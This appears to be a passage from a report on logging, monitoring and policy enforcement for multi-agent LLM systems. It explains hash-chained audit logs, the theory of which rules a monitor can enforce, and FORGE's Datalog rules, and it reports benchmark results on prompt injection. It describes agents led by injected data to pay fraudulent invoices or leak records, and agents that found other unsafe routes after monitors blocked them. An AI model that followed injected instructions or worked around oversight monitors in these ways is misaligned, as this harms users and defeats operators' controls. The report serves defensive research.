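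Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) adapt the definition to agents in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, and their system checks rules against graphs built from such records. They add that a tool call comes before its result, and the result comes before anything an agent does after observing it. The relation includes everything that may have influenced an action, so if the coordinator has worked since eight in the morning, every message it received before the payment order counts as a possible cause. The harness could narrow this down by recording which messages were in the model's context when it wrote the order.

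Messages are harder to put in order when one causes another through a channel that isn't recorded. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request there. The system may put the second request first because it has no information about the call. The same error can occur when one agent acts on what another wrote to an unmonitored shared file.

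### What a hash chain reveals

Somebody may also change a correct record later, and the July 2026 incident at OpenAI involved altered transcripts. One protection is append-only storage, which allows new entries but blocks changes and deletions. An administrator may be able to lift that restriction, so many designs add a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, computes each entry's hash from the previous hash, the entry's sequence number and its contents. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, part of the firm's log might look like this:

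| No. | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mail reader to coordinator: invoice, account ending 3381 | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | Coordinator to payments agent: prepare the payment | a41f | 7c02 |
| 3 | Payments agent to approver: please approve | 7c02 | e95b |

Suppose somebody hides the fraud by changing the account number in entry 1 to the supplier's real one. The new text hashes to 58d3, which doesn't match the stored a41f. If the culprit replaces a41f with 58d3 in entry 1, entry 2 still contains a41f. Correcting entry 2 changes its hash, which breaks the link to entry 3. To make the log consistent again, the culprit has to recompute every entry to the end, and the log no longer ends in e95b.

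A person with full access to the log could do that. *aiAuthZ* therefore makes the latest hash available so that the operator can store a copy elsewhere, such as locked storage or a public log. Anyone who kept e95b would notice the rewrite.

A secret key makes forgery harder still. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports tests of a chain whose hashes depend on such a key. Ten-entry logs were tampered with in five ways, including changing, deleting and reordering entries, and the check detected all 100 attempts of each kind. This follows mathematically as long as the attacker lacks the key, so the tests mainly confirm that the software works. The deletion test removed an entry from the middle of the log. Removing the last entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, and only somebody who knows the latest hash or the number of entries would notice.

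### Who writes the log

A hash chain protects log entries whether they are true or false. If the mail reader's summary wrongly states that the supplier confirmed the new account by telephone, the chain preserves that false statement. It also can't reveal an event that nobody logged.

Zhao proves the second point by comparing two agents. One sends three emails, two with approval and one without, and logs only the two approved ones. The other sends and logs only those two. Their logs are identical, so no check that reads the log alone can establish that every email had approval, whatever signatures the log has. One authenticated email is enough to disprove that claim if a complete log of approvals contains none for it.

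The solution is a second log that the agents and their harness can't write to. In *Hearsay* (2026), a separate process between the harness and the model records every request and reply. Software then compares the two logs. If an entry appears only in the outside log, the harness omitted it, and if it appears only in the harness's log, the harness invented or rewrote it. In Zhao's test of 28 omissions and fabrications, a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none, and the outside log flagged all 28. The test was small, and the researchers planted the falsifications themselves, but the difference is what the proof predicts.

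This position suits teams of agents particularly well. An order passed by function call never crosses the network, but the receiving agent can act on it only after its model receives the text, so a log of requests to the model would contain it. The log would also contain the text of any file that an agent reads into its context.

However, the comparison has to be mechanical. *Hearsay* reports that readers who were simply given the outside log answered questions no better than without it. Most of what they cited from the log was the agent's own words, and the log proves only that the agent produced them.

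If the firm runs both logs, a client still has to trust the firm. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about any append-only log the operator controls, and proposes publishing hashes of selected records on a blockchain while keeping the records private.

### What tracing tools record today

Many companies already collect traces of their software, and a shared format would make it easier to combine traces from different agents. The main effort to create one is OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose format records each operation as a span, with its timing and a reference to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extend the format to agents but still have "Development" status. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its conventions for generative AI and MCP to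 a separate repository in June 2026, which had no official release by 21 August. Field names may therefore change, and a monitor that relies on them would have to be updated.

Spans record which agent called which, but the firm needs to know how information passed between agents. If the coordinator calls the mail reader and later the payments agent, both spans have the coordinator's span as their parent, and the trace doesn't show that the account number went from the mail reader to the payments agent. OpenTelemetry allows extra links between spans, which the firm's engineers could use for the "caused by" field if their harness tracks what caused each message.

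Some exchanges happen before any task begins. AWS's *Secure multi-agent orchestration* recommends recording when one agent looks up another's card, along with the delegation and the result. A record of the lookup would help an investigator if a hostile card had delivered a prompt injection.

### The privacy cost of full content

Traces often leave out the text of messages. Greptime (2026), a database company, notes that OpenTelemetry's Python software for OpenAI models records prompts and answers only if an engineer switches this on. The firm needs the text to check the records rule, but storing it makes the log a second copy of every customer detail the agents handle, with both clients' details in one place. Anyone who can read that log can see information from both sides of the barrier that the separation rule is meant to maintain, so the firm should keep a separate log for each team.

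Storing only hashes avoids much of this, but an investigator can't read a hash. A plain hash also does little to hide something as short as an account number, because a computer can try every possible number. *aiAuthZ* stores the text in encrypted form and erases it after a set period, but keeps the entry, its hash and the decision. The chain covers a hash of the text instead of the encrypted copy, so it remains valid after the erasure. An auditor can still confirm that the monitor allowed message 4, but can no longer read the account number.

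### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require some companies to keep logs. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 places the same duty on companies that provide the systems.

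As of December 2026, none of these duties applies. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the amendment to 27 July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) starts the duties on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

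The bookkeeping firm's work is probably not high-risk, but it would be if the same agents began to screen job applicants. Even then, Article 12 would give the firm little guidance on what to record. It lists purposes, such as identifying risks and monitoring operation. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include details such as the times of use and the people who verified a match. It doesn't mention senders, causes or approvals, so a company might comply and still be unable to trace an account number through its agents.

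Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details, and the amending regulation lists their late preparation as one reason for the delay. Zhao found that in September 2026 an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was still awaiting approval.

The duty to keep logs also applies only to logs under a company's control, so it would not cover the bank's half of an exchange with the bank's agent.

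## Which security rules can a monitor check at all?

Even with a complete and accurate log of every exchange, the bookkeeping firm's monitor couldn't enforce every rule the firm might write. Some violations don't happen at any particular moment, and others leave no sign in the record of a run. Computer scientists proved these limits for ordinary programs, and the proofs assume so little about how a program works that they apply to agents too.

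### Rules about a single run

A trace is the recorded sequence of events in one run of a system. A rule is a property of single traces if a monitor can decide whether a trace complies by looking at that trace alone. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) represents such a property as a set *P* of allowed traces. If *T* is the set of all traces the system could produce, the system complies when *T* ⊆ *P*, meaning that every possible trace is allowed.

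The payment rule is a property of this kind. It allows a trace if a human approval comes before each payment that needs it. "Every request is eventually answered" is one too, since it only requires each request to be answered later in the same trace. A rule that the average response time must be under a second is also one if the average is taken within each run, but not if it is taken over all runs, because a slow run is then acceptable if the other runs are fast enough.

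### Monitors that can only watch and halt

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is observe a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do next or what it might have done instead, so a rule has to meet three conditions:

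1. It is a property of single traces, because the monitor observes only one run.
2. Once a partial trace breaks the rule, nothing later can repair it. The program may stop at any point, so the monitor can't allow a violation in the hope that a later step will put it right.
3. Every trace that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps. Otherwise, the monitor would never have a reason to halt the program.

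Rules that meet all three conditions are called safety properties. Each one forbids some bad thing from happening, and any violation occurs at a definite moment. Schneider proved that a monitor limited to watching a system and halting it cannot enforce any other rules.

"No payment before approval" is a safety property. If the sixth event is a payment and none of the first five is its approval, the violation occurs at the sixth event, and a later approval can't undo it. The monitor therefore has to stop the payments agent just before the sixth event. "Every request is eventually answered" is a liveness property, a rule that requires something good to happen eventually. It fails the second condition because even if a client has waited a month, an answer tomorrow would still satisfy the rule, so the monitor can never declare a violation. In Schneider's commercial example, a monitor can prevent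 a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver.

The usual solution is to add a deadline. "Answer every request within 24 hours" is a safety property, because after 24 hours the monitor can check whether the trace contains an answer. The monitor can detect a missed deadline but can't prevent one, because time keeps passing even if it halts the agents. Schneider notes that a similar limit becomes enforceable if it is measured in program steps instead of seconds.

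To enforce a safety property, the monitor runs a simple state machine, which Schneider calls a security automaton, alongside the program. For the payment rule, its state is a list of approved payments that the agent hasn't yet made. Each approval adds a payment to the list. When the agent tries to make a payment on the list, the monitor allows it and removes the entry. If the agent tries to make any other payment, the automaton has no permitted move, so the monitor halts the agent. Several such monitors can run together and enforce all their rules, so the firm can keep its mail check in the harness and its payment check at the gateway.

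The automaton also depends on a correct definition of each event. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if the definition of "sending" includes every way to send a message, which is again the requirement of complete mediation.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) applies the same theory to agents that test websites for security flaws. In the paper's example, a client allows two types of web request to its own subdomains, up to 10,000 in total. These limits are safety properties, and the agent would exceed the total at request 10,001. If a page on the client's site redirects the agent to a different domain, the monitor allows the request for that page but denies the request that would follow the redirect.

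David and colleagues prove that the agent's actions will comply with the policy whatever its language model does, even under a prompt injection. The proof assumes that every action passes through the monitor and that the software describes each action to the monitor correctly. It doesn't cover data hidden inside a permitted request.

### Monitors that can hold back or add events

Real monitors can often do more than halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can also suppress an action while the program continues, or insert an action of their own. They required that the resulting actions always comply with the rule, and that the monitor not change the meaning of the program's actions if those already complied. Without the second requirement, a monitor could enforce any rule by blocking everything.

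Suppose the firm requires a ledger entry for every payment, either before or after it. A payment without an entry breaks the rule, but a later entry repairs it. If a monitor that can only halt the agent stops the payment, it also stops runs in which the entry would have followed. If it allows the payment, the entry may never come. An edit automaton, the model of the more capable monitor, holds the payment back while the agent continues. Once the agent writes the ledger entry, the monitor releases both.

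For runs that end, this method can enforce any property of single traces that a computer can check. The monitor holds actions back until the sequence so far complies, then releases them. Many agents run as services with no planned end, and *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that fewer rules can be enforced on endless runs. Apart from an unusual special case, an edit automaton can enforce a rule on them only if the compliant endless runs are exactly those that keep returning to a point where everything so far complies. All safety properties meet this condition, as do some liveness properties, such as a rule that any run that takes an action must eventually perform an audit.

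A rule that every opened resource must eventually be closed doesn't qualify if there are two or more resources. A program can always open another resource before closing the previous one, so each is eventually closed but there is never a moment when all are closed. Requests and answers can overlap in the same way. If a new letter always arrives before the firm's agents have answered the previous one, the monitor can never release the actions it is holding.

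The practical gain for language-model agents is probably modest. The 2003 paper shows that edit automata can enforce only safety properties if each action has to take effect before the program attempts the next and the program could attempt any sequence of actions. Agents mostly work step by step, because the model reads the result of one tool call before choosing the next. The monitor can hold back a payment if a reply such as "payment queued" is enough for the agent to continue. It can't hold back a lookup, because the agent needs the answer. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it also can't hold back an email until the reply arrives, because the recipient can't reply to an email that hasn't been sent.

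### Why isolation is harder

The separation rule, under which the firm's two client teams must exchange nothing, is not a property of single traces. Goguen and Meseguer, in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the classic definition of such a rule, called noninterference, in 1982. Take any sequence of commands *w* and remove all those issued by group A. As lecture slides from Purdue University explain, A does not interfere with group B if B would observe the same thing either way:

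view of B after *w* = view of B after *w* without A's commands

In *Proof of Separability*, Rushby (1982) described isolation as the requirement that each user of a shared computer be unable to distinguish it from a private machine.

Both definitions compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Imagine that the firm's two teams send payments through a shared server, which gives each team a numbered slot. The monitor records three events:

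1. Client A's team submits a payment.
2. Client B's team asks for a slot.
3. The server gives client B's team slot 2.

Whether B's team has learned anything about client A depends on how the server assigns slots.

| How the server assigns slots | B's slot if A's team submits a payment | B's slot if A's team does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 2 is always reserved for B | 2 | 2 |
| Each team gets the first free slot | 2 | 1 |

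B's team learns nothing from the number if slots are reserved, but with the first-free method it can work out that client A is making a payment. The monitor's trace is identical in both cases, and the only difference is in a run that never took place. The leak is a single bit, but the argument would be the same for a larger leak.

Clarkson and Schneider use the term hyperproperty for a rule about a system's whole set of possible runs. A system complies with a hyperproperty *H* if its set of runs *T* is one of the sets that *H* allows, written *T* ∈ *H*. A monitor that observes one run at a time can't enforce noninterference exactly, because it has no other runs to compare.

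Engineers can sometimes check such a rule before the system runs. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) presents two logics in which a formula can refer to several runs at once, and a prototype program that checks rules written in part of one of them. The slot server is simple enough to check this way, but an agent is much harder to check because nobody has a comparably precise description of what its language model will do.

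The firm could also repeat B's work without A's team and compare the results. But Goguen and Meseguer assumed a system that always responds to the same commands in the same way, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. A later version, generalised noninterference, allows for such variation by requiring only that anything B could observe in one run remains possible whatever A does. This guarantee is weak because it ignores probabilities. If a payment by client A raised B's chance of getting slot 2 from one in ten to nine in ten, the system would still pass.

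Restricting a system can also break its isolation, though it can never break a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The system complies because its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If it is restricted to output only the secret bit, it no longer complies, even though every remaining run was possible before. A monitor that blocks some of the agents' actions could cause the same problem.

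### A stricter rule and its cost

Since a monitor can't enforce isolation exactly, it has to enforce something stricter. Schneider notes that monitors described as preventing information flow do this in practice. The firm could forbid each team from using anything the other has changed. This rule is a safety property, and B's team would break it by asking for a slot after A's team had submitted a payment.

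The stricter rule prevents the leak from the first-free method, but it also blocks the request when slots are reserved and the answer would be harmless. It would also stop B's team from reading a shared table of public tax rates if A's team had updated it.

The rule also creates a leak. The monitor refuses B's request only if A's team has used the server, so B's team can tell from a refusal that client A is making a payment. To avoid this, the monitor must refuse B's team whether or not A's team has done anything. In practice, each team then needs its own server, which is close to Rushby's private machine.

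Noninterference is also too strict for an agent that has to share some private information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests from outsiders. The assistant's replies depend on the user's private calendar, so it violates noninterference even when it works as intended.

Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. A leak counts against the real agent only if the imaginary one would not have leaked the same information. If a malicious email makes the agent send the calendar, the agent still passes, because an ordinary meeting request would have had the same result, but it fails if it also sends a password reset code.

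Dongol proves that an agent meets this standard if, when it first reads untrusted text, a monitor permanently removes every tool an injection could use. The proof covers injections that trigger a single tool call, and attackers who observe the agent's messages but not their timing. But an agent that loses its email tool this way can't answer the message it has just read. The theory also requires a plan fixed in advance and excludes multi-agent systems, so it doesn't yet cover the firm's records rule, where a customer's details may pass through several agents.

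### Events that look identical to the monitor

A monitor may also be unable to check a rule because it sees only part of what happens. A kernel monitor can record that the mail reader saved a file in a shared folder, but not what the file contained. If the firm allows the mail reader to save blank forms there but not customer details, a permitted action and a forbidden one can produce the same record. The monitor has to treat both the same way, so it will either miss the violation or flag the permitted action.

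The same is true of whole traces. In Zhao's example, two agents had identical logs, but only one had sent an email without approval. Unlike the slot server's leak, this problem can be solved directly by observing more. A check in the harness could read the file and distinguish a blank form from a customer list.

When better observation is too expensive or impossible, the operator can change the rule instead. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) examines how a monitor's ability to distinguish runs of the system limits which norms, or rules of conduct, it can check. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) shows how to replace a norm that a monitor can't check reliably with an approximation that it can, chosen to miss as few violations as possible.

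The firm could ban the mail reader from saving any file in the shared folder. That would catch every violation but also stop the blank forms. If the monitor records file sizes, the firm could instead ban files larger than the largest blank form. Every alarm would then be justified, but a short customer list would get through.

### One law beside every agent

A single monitor that handles every message becomes a bottleneck as the system grows, and its failure can stop all the agents. In *Law-Governed Interaction* (2000), Minsky and Ungureanu proposed instead giving each agent a controller, a trusted program that handles its messages. Every controller applies the same set of rules, called the law.

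When one agent sends a message to another, the sender's controller receives it first. The controller applies the law to the message and to the sender's control state, a small record that the sender can't change. The law may require the controller to forward the message, alter it, ignore it or update the control state. If the controller forwards the message, the recipient's controller applies the law again before delivering it. Each decision uses only the event and the local control state, so the controllers don't need to consult a central server.

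Minsky and Ungureanu illustrate this with a database that many programs share. Each program has a query budget, and its controller subtracts one for each query. A program can also give part of its budget to another. If a program with three queries left gives one away, it has two left, and the recipient's controller adds one to the recipient's budget when the message arrives.

The firm could enforce the payment rule similarly. When a person approves a payment, the payments agent's controller stores the amount and account number in the agent's control state. It lets a matching payment through once and then deletes the entry. Controllers can also handle deadlines by recording an obligation when a request arrives. The law determines what happens when the obligation falls due, such as an alert to a manager.

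This design suits language-model agents because the controller treats an agent only as a source and recipient of messages. Minsky (2014) develops the approach further in *Bracing Heterogeneous Distribted Systems via Built-in Frameworks* and emphasises that the control doesn't depend on the components' code.

However, the 2000 paper addresses accidental violations and leaves malicious ones to other work. The law also applies to agents only when they send messages through their controllers. The firm can enforce this for payments by making the payment tool accept only messages from controllers, but agents could still bypass the controllers by leaving a file in a shared folder.

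### Rules about where data can travel

Some rules depend on connections across the whole system, so no single controller can check them from its own agent's state. The records rule is one of these if the firm wants to block every route by which a customer record could reach an outsider. The records agent may have no direct channel to the outside, but it can reach the coordinator, which can reach the writer, which can send letters.

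*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) showed that metric first-order temporal logic, a common type of rule language, can't express this in general. The language can describe individual records and agents, the order of events, and time limits. It can express the payment rule, for instance, including a requirement that the approval be less than a day old.

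A formula can state that a record could reach an outsider in one step, in two steps, or in any fixed number of steps, but to cover routes of every length it would have to keep growing with the network. Logicians have long known that no single first-order formula can express reachability for networks of every size. Kekatos and colleagues argue in a short proof sketch that adding time doesn't help, because the temporal part of the logic links different moments, not the successive steps of a route at a single moment.

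This limit hardly matters for a small, fixed system. With the firm's ten agents and one outside recipient, a route that never repeats an agent has at most ten steps, so a long formula would be enough. But if a coordinator can start any number of helpers during a task, each may lengthen the route, and the firm would have to set a maximum length in advance. The result also doesn't apply to logics that allow recursion, in which a rule can refer to itself.

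A monitor can check this kind of containment, but not isolation. A violation occurs at a definite moment, when someone opens the channel that completes a route, and an ordinary graph search can find that route. Kekatos and colleagues use such a search alongside a temporal monitor. Their rule blocks the channel before any record moves, so it also blocks channels that no record would have used.

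## How is an exchange checked against a written rule?

A rule that blocks every route from the customer files to the outside also stops letters that contain no customer data. To stop only the letters that contain customer data, a monitor has to check each exchange as it happens. How much other information the monitor needs depends on the rule.

### Three rules, from one message to several agents

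The mail rule, under which the mail reader may message only the coordinator, requires nothing but the message itself. In Datalog, a logic language that researchers developed for querying databases, it takes one line:

```
Deny(m) :- Sender(m, mail_reader), not Recipient(m, coordinator).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and", so the monitor denies message *m* if the mail reader sent it to anyone except the coordinator. The monitor can discard the message right after this check.

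The payment rule looks just as short:

```
Deny(p) :- Payment(p), not Approved(p).
```

The payment rule depends on an earlier event, the approval, so the monitor must keep a record of past events. Palumbo and colleagues enforced a similar rule on a coding assistant, which could publish its code only after the code had passed a security scan. A scan counted only for edits made before it, since it could not cover later changes. A monitor that watches only the payments agent can keep the record it needs, because that agent both requests the approval and makes the payment.

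The records rule forbids sending an outsider anything derived from a customer record. Suppose an outsider emails to ask how much one of the client's customers owes, and the team answers. The table lists the main events in simplified form.

| Event | What happens | Depends directly on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mail reader opens the outsider's email | none |
| 2 | The mail reader passes the question to the coordinator | 1 |
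| 3 | The coordinator asks the records agent for the balance | 2 |
| 4 | The customer file returns a balance of 1,950 euros to the records agent | 3 |
| 5 | The records agent reports the balance to the coordinator | 4 |
| 6 | The coordinator asks the writer to reply with the balance | 2 and 5 |
| 7 | The writer proposes an email to the outsider | 6 |

A monitor that watches only the writer has events 6 and 7, but only event 4, two handoffs earlier, identifies the number as part of a customer record. To apply the rule, the monitor needs events from the records agent, the coordinator and the writer, as well as the links between them.

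### How FORGE reaches a verdict

Palumbo and colleagues built a system called FORGE to check rules of this sort. It works in six steps:

1. Software wrapped around the agents records every message, tool call and tool result as an event.
2. The software draws an edge from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. A message written by a language model gets an edge from every message in the history that the model received.
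3. When an agent proposes an action, such as sending an email, the software holds it.
4. The monitor follows the edges backwards to collect everything that may have influenced the action. If its copy of the graph is out of date, it waits. It also verifies the credentials of whoever is asking.
5. A Datalog engine works out everything that follows from these facts and the operator's rules.
6. If a denial follows, the monitor blocks the action, even if another rule allows it. If only a permission follows, the action goes ahead, and if neither does, the operator's default applies.

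After a denial, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

FORGE's main example uses two labels. An event is "tainted" if untrusted input may have influenced it, and it "holds a secret" if sensitive data may have. Adapted to the firm, the rules are:

```
Tainted(x) :- FromOutside(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
HoldsSecret(x) :- CustomerRecord(x).
HoldsSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HoldsSecret(y).
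Deny(x) :- GoesOutside(x), HoldsSecret(x), Tainted(x).
```

To check the email in event 7, the monitor starts with the dependencies in the table and three other facts: event 1 came from outside, event 4 is a customer record, and event 7 would go outside. The first rule marks event 1 as tainted. The second rule extends the taint to event 2, which depends on event 1, and then to events 3 through 7 in turn. The third rule marks event 4 as containing a secret, and the fourth extends that label to events 5, 6 and 7. Event 7 then meets all the conditions of the last rule, so FORGE blocks the email before anyone receives it.

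If the monitor had recorded only events 6 and 7, neither label would have had a starting point. Datalog treats whatever it can't derive as false, so no denial would have followed.

The second and fourth rules are recursive, because each defines a label in terms of the same label on an earlier event. This lets them follow a chain of any length, which a first-order temporal formula can't do. Datalog evaluation still finishes on any finite set of facts, so an action that FORGE holds will get a verdict.

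The firm's records rule is stricter than the last line because it forbids the disclosure even when no outsider prompted it. To express the records rule, the firm would delete the `Tainted` condition. This would have little effect, because most of the team's jobs begin with mail from outside, so nearly everything the team does is tainted.

A more serious problem is that the labels spread too easily. Once the coordinator has received one customer's balance, FORGE assumes that every later message the coordinator writes from the same history may depend on that balance. By mid-morning, the writer could no longer send even a change of office hours. Palumbo and colleagues accept unnecessary edges because these err on the side of blocking, whereas a missing edge hides an influence from the monitor. The firm could reduce the problem by giving the coordinator a fresh context for each job, or by writing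 rules about individual details instead of whole messages.

### The two assumptions behind the guarantee

FORGE guarantees that an action the rules deny will never run, whatever the language model does. The guarantee rests on two assumptions.

The first is complete mediation, which means that no relevant action bypasses the monitor. FORGE covers tool calls in several agent frameworks and requests made through two common web libraries. Its guarantees do not cover actions that take another route.

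The second is faithful observation, meaning the facts given to the rules must correctly describe the events, their dependencies and the identities involved. Suppose the records agent saves the balance in the shared folder and the writer opens the file. FORGE needs an edge between the two operations, or the letter will appear to contain no secret. Somebody must also have marked the customer files as sensitive beforehand.

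Because Datalog treats missing facts as false, a gap in the record can make one rule block too much and another allow too much. The payment rule blocks a legitimate payment if the record of its approval is missing, and somebody will complain. But if an edge from a customer record is missing, the records rule allows the letter through, and probably nobody will notice.

### What the tests measured

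The clearest test with several agents used MALADE, a system in which five agents assess whether a type of medicine is linked to a health outcome. One of them retrieves drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration, and the policy required it to get a supervisor's approval first. An approval was valid only for the session that obtained it. The researchers asked three medical questions five times each, for 15 trials with FORGE and 15 without. Without FORGE, the agent retrieved data 40 times without approval. With FORGE, it never did, because FORGE blocked 40 attempts and the agent then obtained approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions, and FORGE raised the mean time per trial from 59 to 67 seconds.

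This is good evidence that FORGE can enforce the order of steps in a working team. It is weaker evidence that approval works as a safeguard, because the agent was instructed after each block to keep asking until it succeeded, and because no one was attacking the system.

A test of attacks used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while some of the data it reads contains hidden instructions. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Each configuration went through 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks five times. The table shows the results with AgentDojo's own defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results, switched on throughout.

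| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | User's task completed despite an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Model chooses permitted tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, rules on the whole context | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, rules on individual details | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The rules on the whole context come from FIDES, an earlier system, and forbid any consequential action once the agent's context contains untrusted text. The completion rate is low under these rules because agents often have to read untrusted text to do their job. Palumbo and colleagues wrote the rules on individual details, which allow an action after the agent has read untrusted text as long as the user requested that kind of action and its destination comes from the user or another trusted source.

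A rule like this would have stopped the bookkeeping firm from paying the stranger's invoice. The account number matched nothing in the firm's supplier file, so the monitor would have denied the payment however routine the coordinator's order looked. It would also have denied a payment to a real supplier that had changed banks, so the firm would need a way for a person to confirm the new number and enter it in the file.

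The remaining 0.9% overstates what got past FORGE. AgentDojo counted 43 successes over the 4,745 attacks, but in 33 of them the agent only attempted the attacker's actions, and FORGE blocked them all. In the other ten, the agent recommended a hotel that the attacker wanted to promote. FORGE checked tool calls in this test, not the agent's final answer to its user. That gap matters to the firm because its human approver relies on text from the payments agent.

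FORGE reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed by 21 percentage points. It blocked something in 151 of the 485 harmless runs, and the agent completed its task in only 36 of those. Having a model choose the tools in advance caused about half as large a reduction and stopped most attacks. This might be the better choice for an agent that books meetings, but for one that sends payments, lowering the attack success rate from 3.1% to 0.9% could justify FORGE's greater loss of harmless work.

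On a different benchmark, τ²-Bench, blocking improved the results. Agents in this benchmark have to follow long written policies while serving simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Averaged over three models, FORGE raised task success from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. Agents completed 160 of the 199 trials in which FORGE blocked something. In many of these blocks, the agent had skipped a step it could still complete, such as getting the customer's confirmation. That probably explains much of the difference from AgentDojo, where an agent can't change where its data came from.

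The systematic review *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much worse result on τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. A monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. The two results aren't directly comparable, because τ²-Bench mostly checks the final state of the database and can count a task as successful even if the agent broke a rule along the way. The review also notes that the τ-Bench finding rests on a single study.

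Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. With 32 agents running at once on the airline tasks, FORGE's monitor took a median of 0.19 milliseconds to authorise an action, or 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. Most of the extra time in MALADE came from agents retrying after a block.

### A case study of privacy between agents

Palumbo and colleagues also applied FORGE to OpenClaw, a framework for personal assistants in which one agent can serve several people through different messaging apps. The agent uses one memory for all these conversations, so when its owner's manager asks about a meeting, it could reveal a health problem that the owner mentioned in private.

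The researchers first removed the shared memory. They split the assistant into four agents, one each for the owner, the manager, the project team and an outside client, and gave each agent its own files. The agents could communicate with one another only through a single tool, and FORGE checked every question before it arrived and every answer before it left. The policy allowed questions in four of the 12 possible directions.

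In one scenario, the manager's agent asked whether the owner was free that week. The owner's agent drafted a reply that mentioned medical appointments, dinner with the owner's parents and stress over a failed client pitch. FORGE blocked the reply because a rule forbade giving reasons for being unavailable. For the second attempt, the model received only its rejected draft and an explanation of the problem, so it had no further private details to draw on. The new reply gave only the times, and FORGE delivered it.

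The labels used for the customer's balance would not have worked here, because both replies depended on the same private conversations and would both have been marked as secret. FORGE used a second language model to read the text and tell the replies apart, and that model can make mistakes. The case study demonstrates the method on two scenarios but does not measure how often the model is wrong.

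In the other scenario, which didn't need such a judgement, the client's agent asked about an unreleased product. The policy allowed an answer only if the graph contained a vice-president's approval that led to the answer. That approval was missing, and no rewording by an agent could replace it.

### Other ways to write and enforce the rules

A firm that needed only the mail and payment rules could use something simpler than a graph. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) write each rule as a triggering event, a condition and a response. In their example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also respond by stopping the agent, running a predefined action, or having a language model re-examine the plan.

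Sistla and colleagues class AgentSpec as stateless, meaning that it judges each action without regard to earlier ones. This seems slightly harsh, because AgentSpec's formal definition considers a planned action together with the run so far, and users can define their own conditions. An engineer could probably express the payment rule in AgentSpec, but would have to write the code that records approvals.

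*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different difficulty, that the permissions an agent needs depend on its task. The system blocks every tool call unless a rule allows it. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In one example, the user asks to be sent a summary on the messaging service Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's account, Progent narrows the permission so that the agent can send messages only to that account.

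An injected instruction could fool the model that proposes these changes. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether a change only removes permissions. If so, the change takes effect immediately, but a change that adds any permission needs approval from a person or a preset answer. An operator can preset Progent to approve every addition, which would give up most of the protection. In Shi and colleagues' test on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of changes needed approval. The undefended agent in that test was more vulnerable than the one Palumbo and colleagues used, so the two systems' final attack rates don't show which is better.

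Progent can guard every agent in a team, and its developers tested it on multi-agent systems. But it doesn't record how one agent's message influenced another's. It could control whom the writer emails, but not whether the email contains a balance from the customer files.

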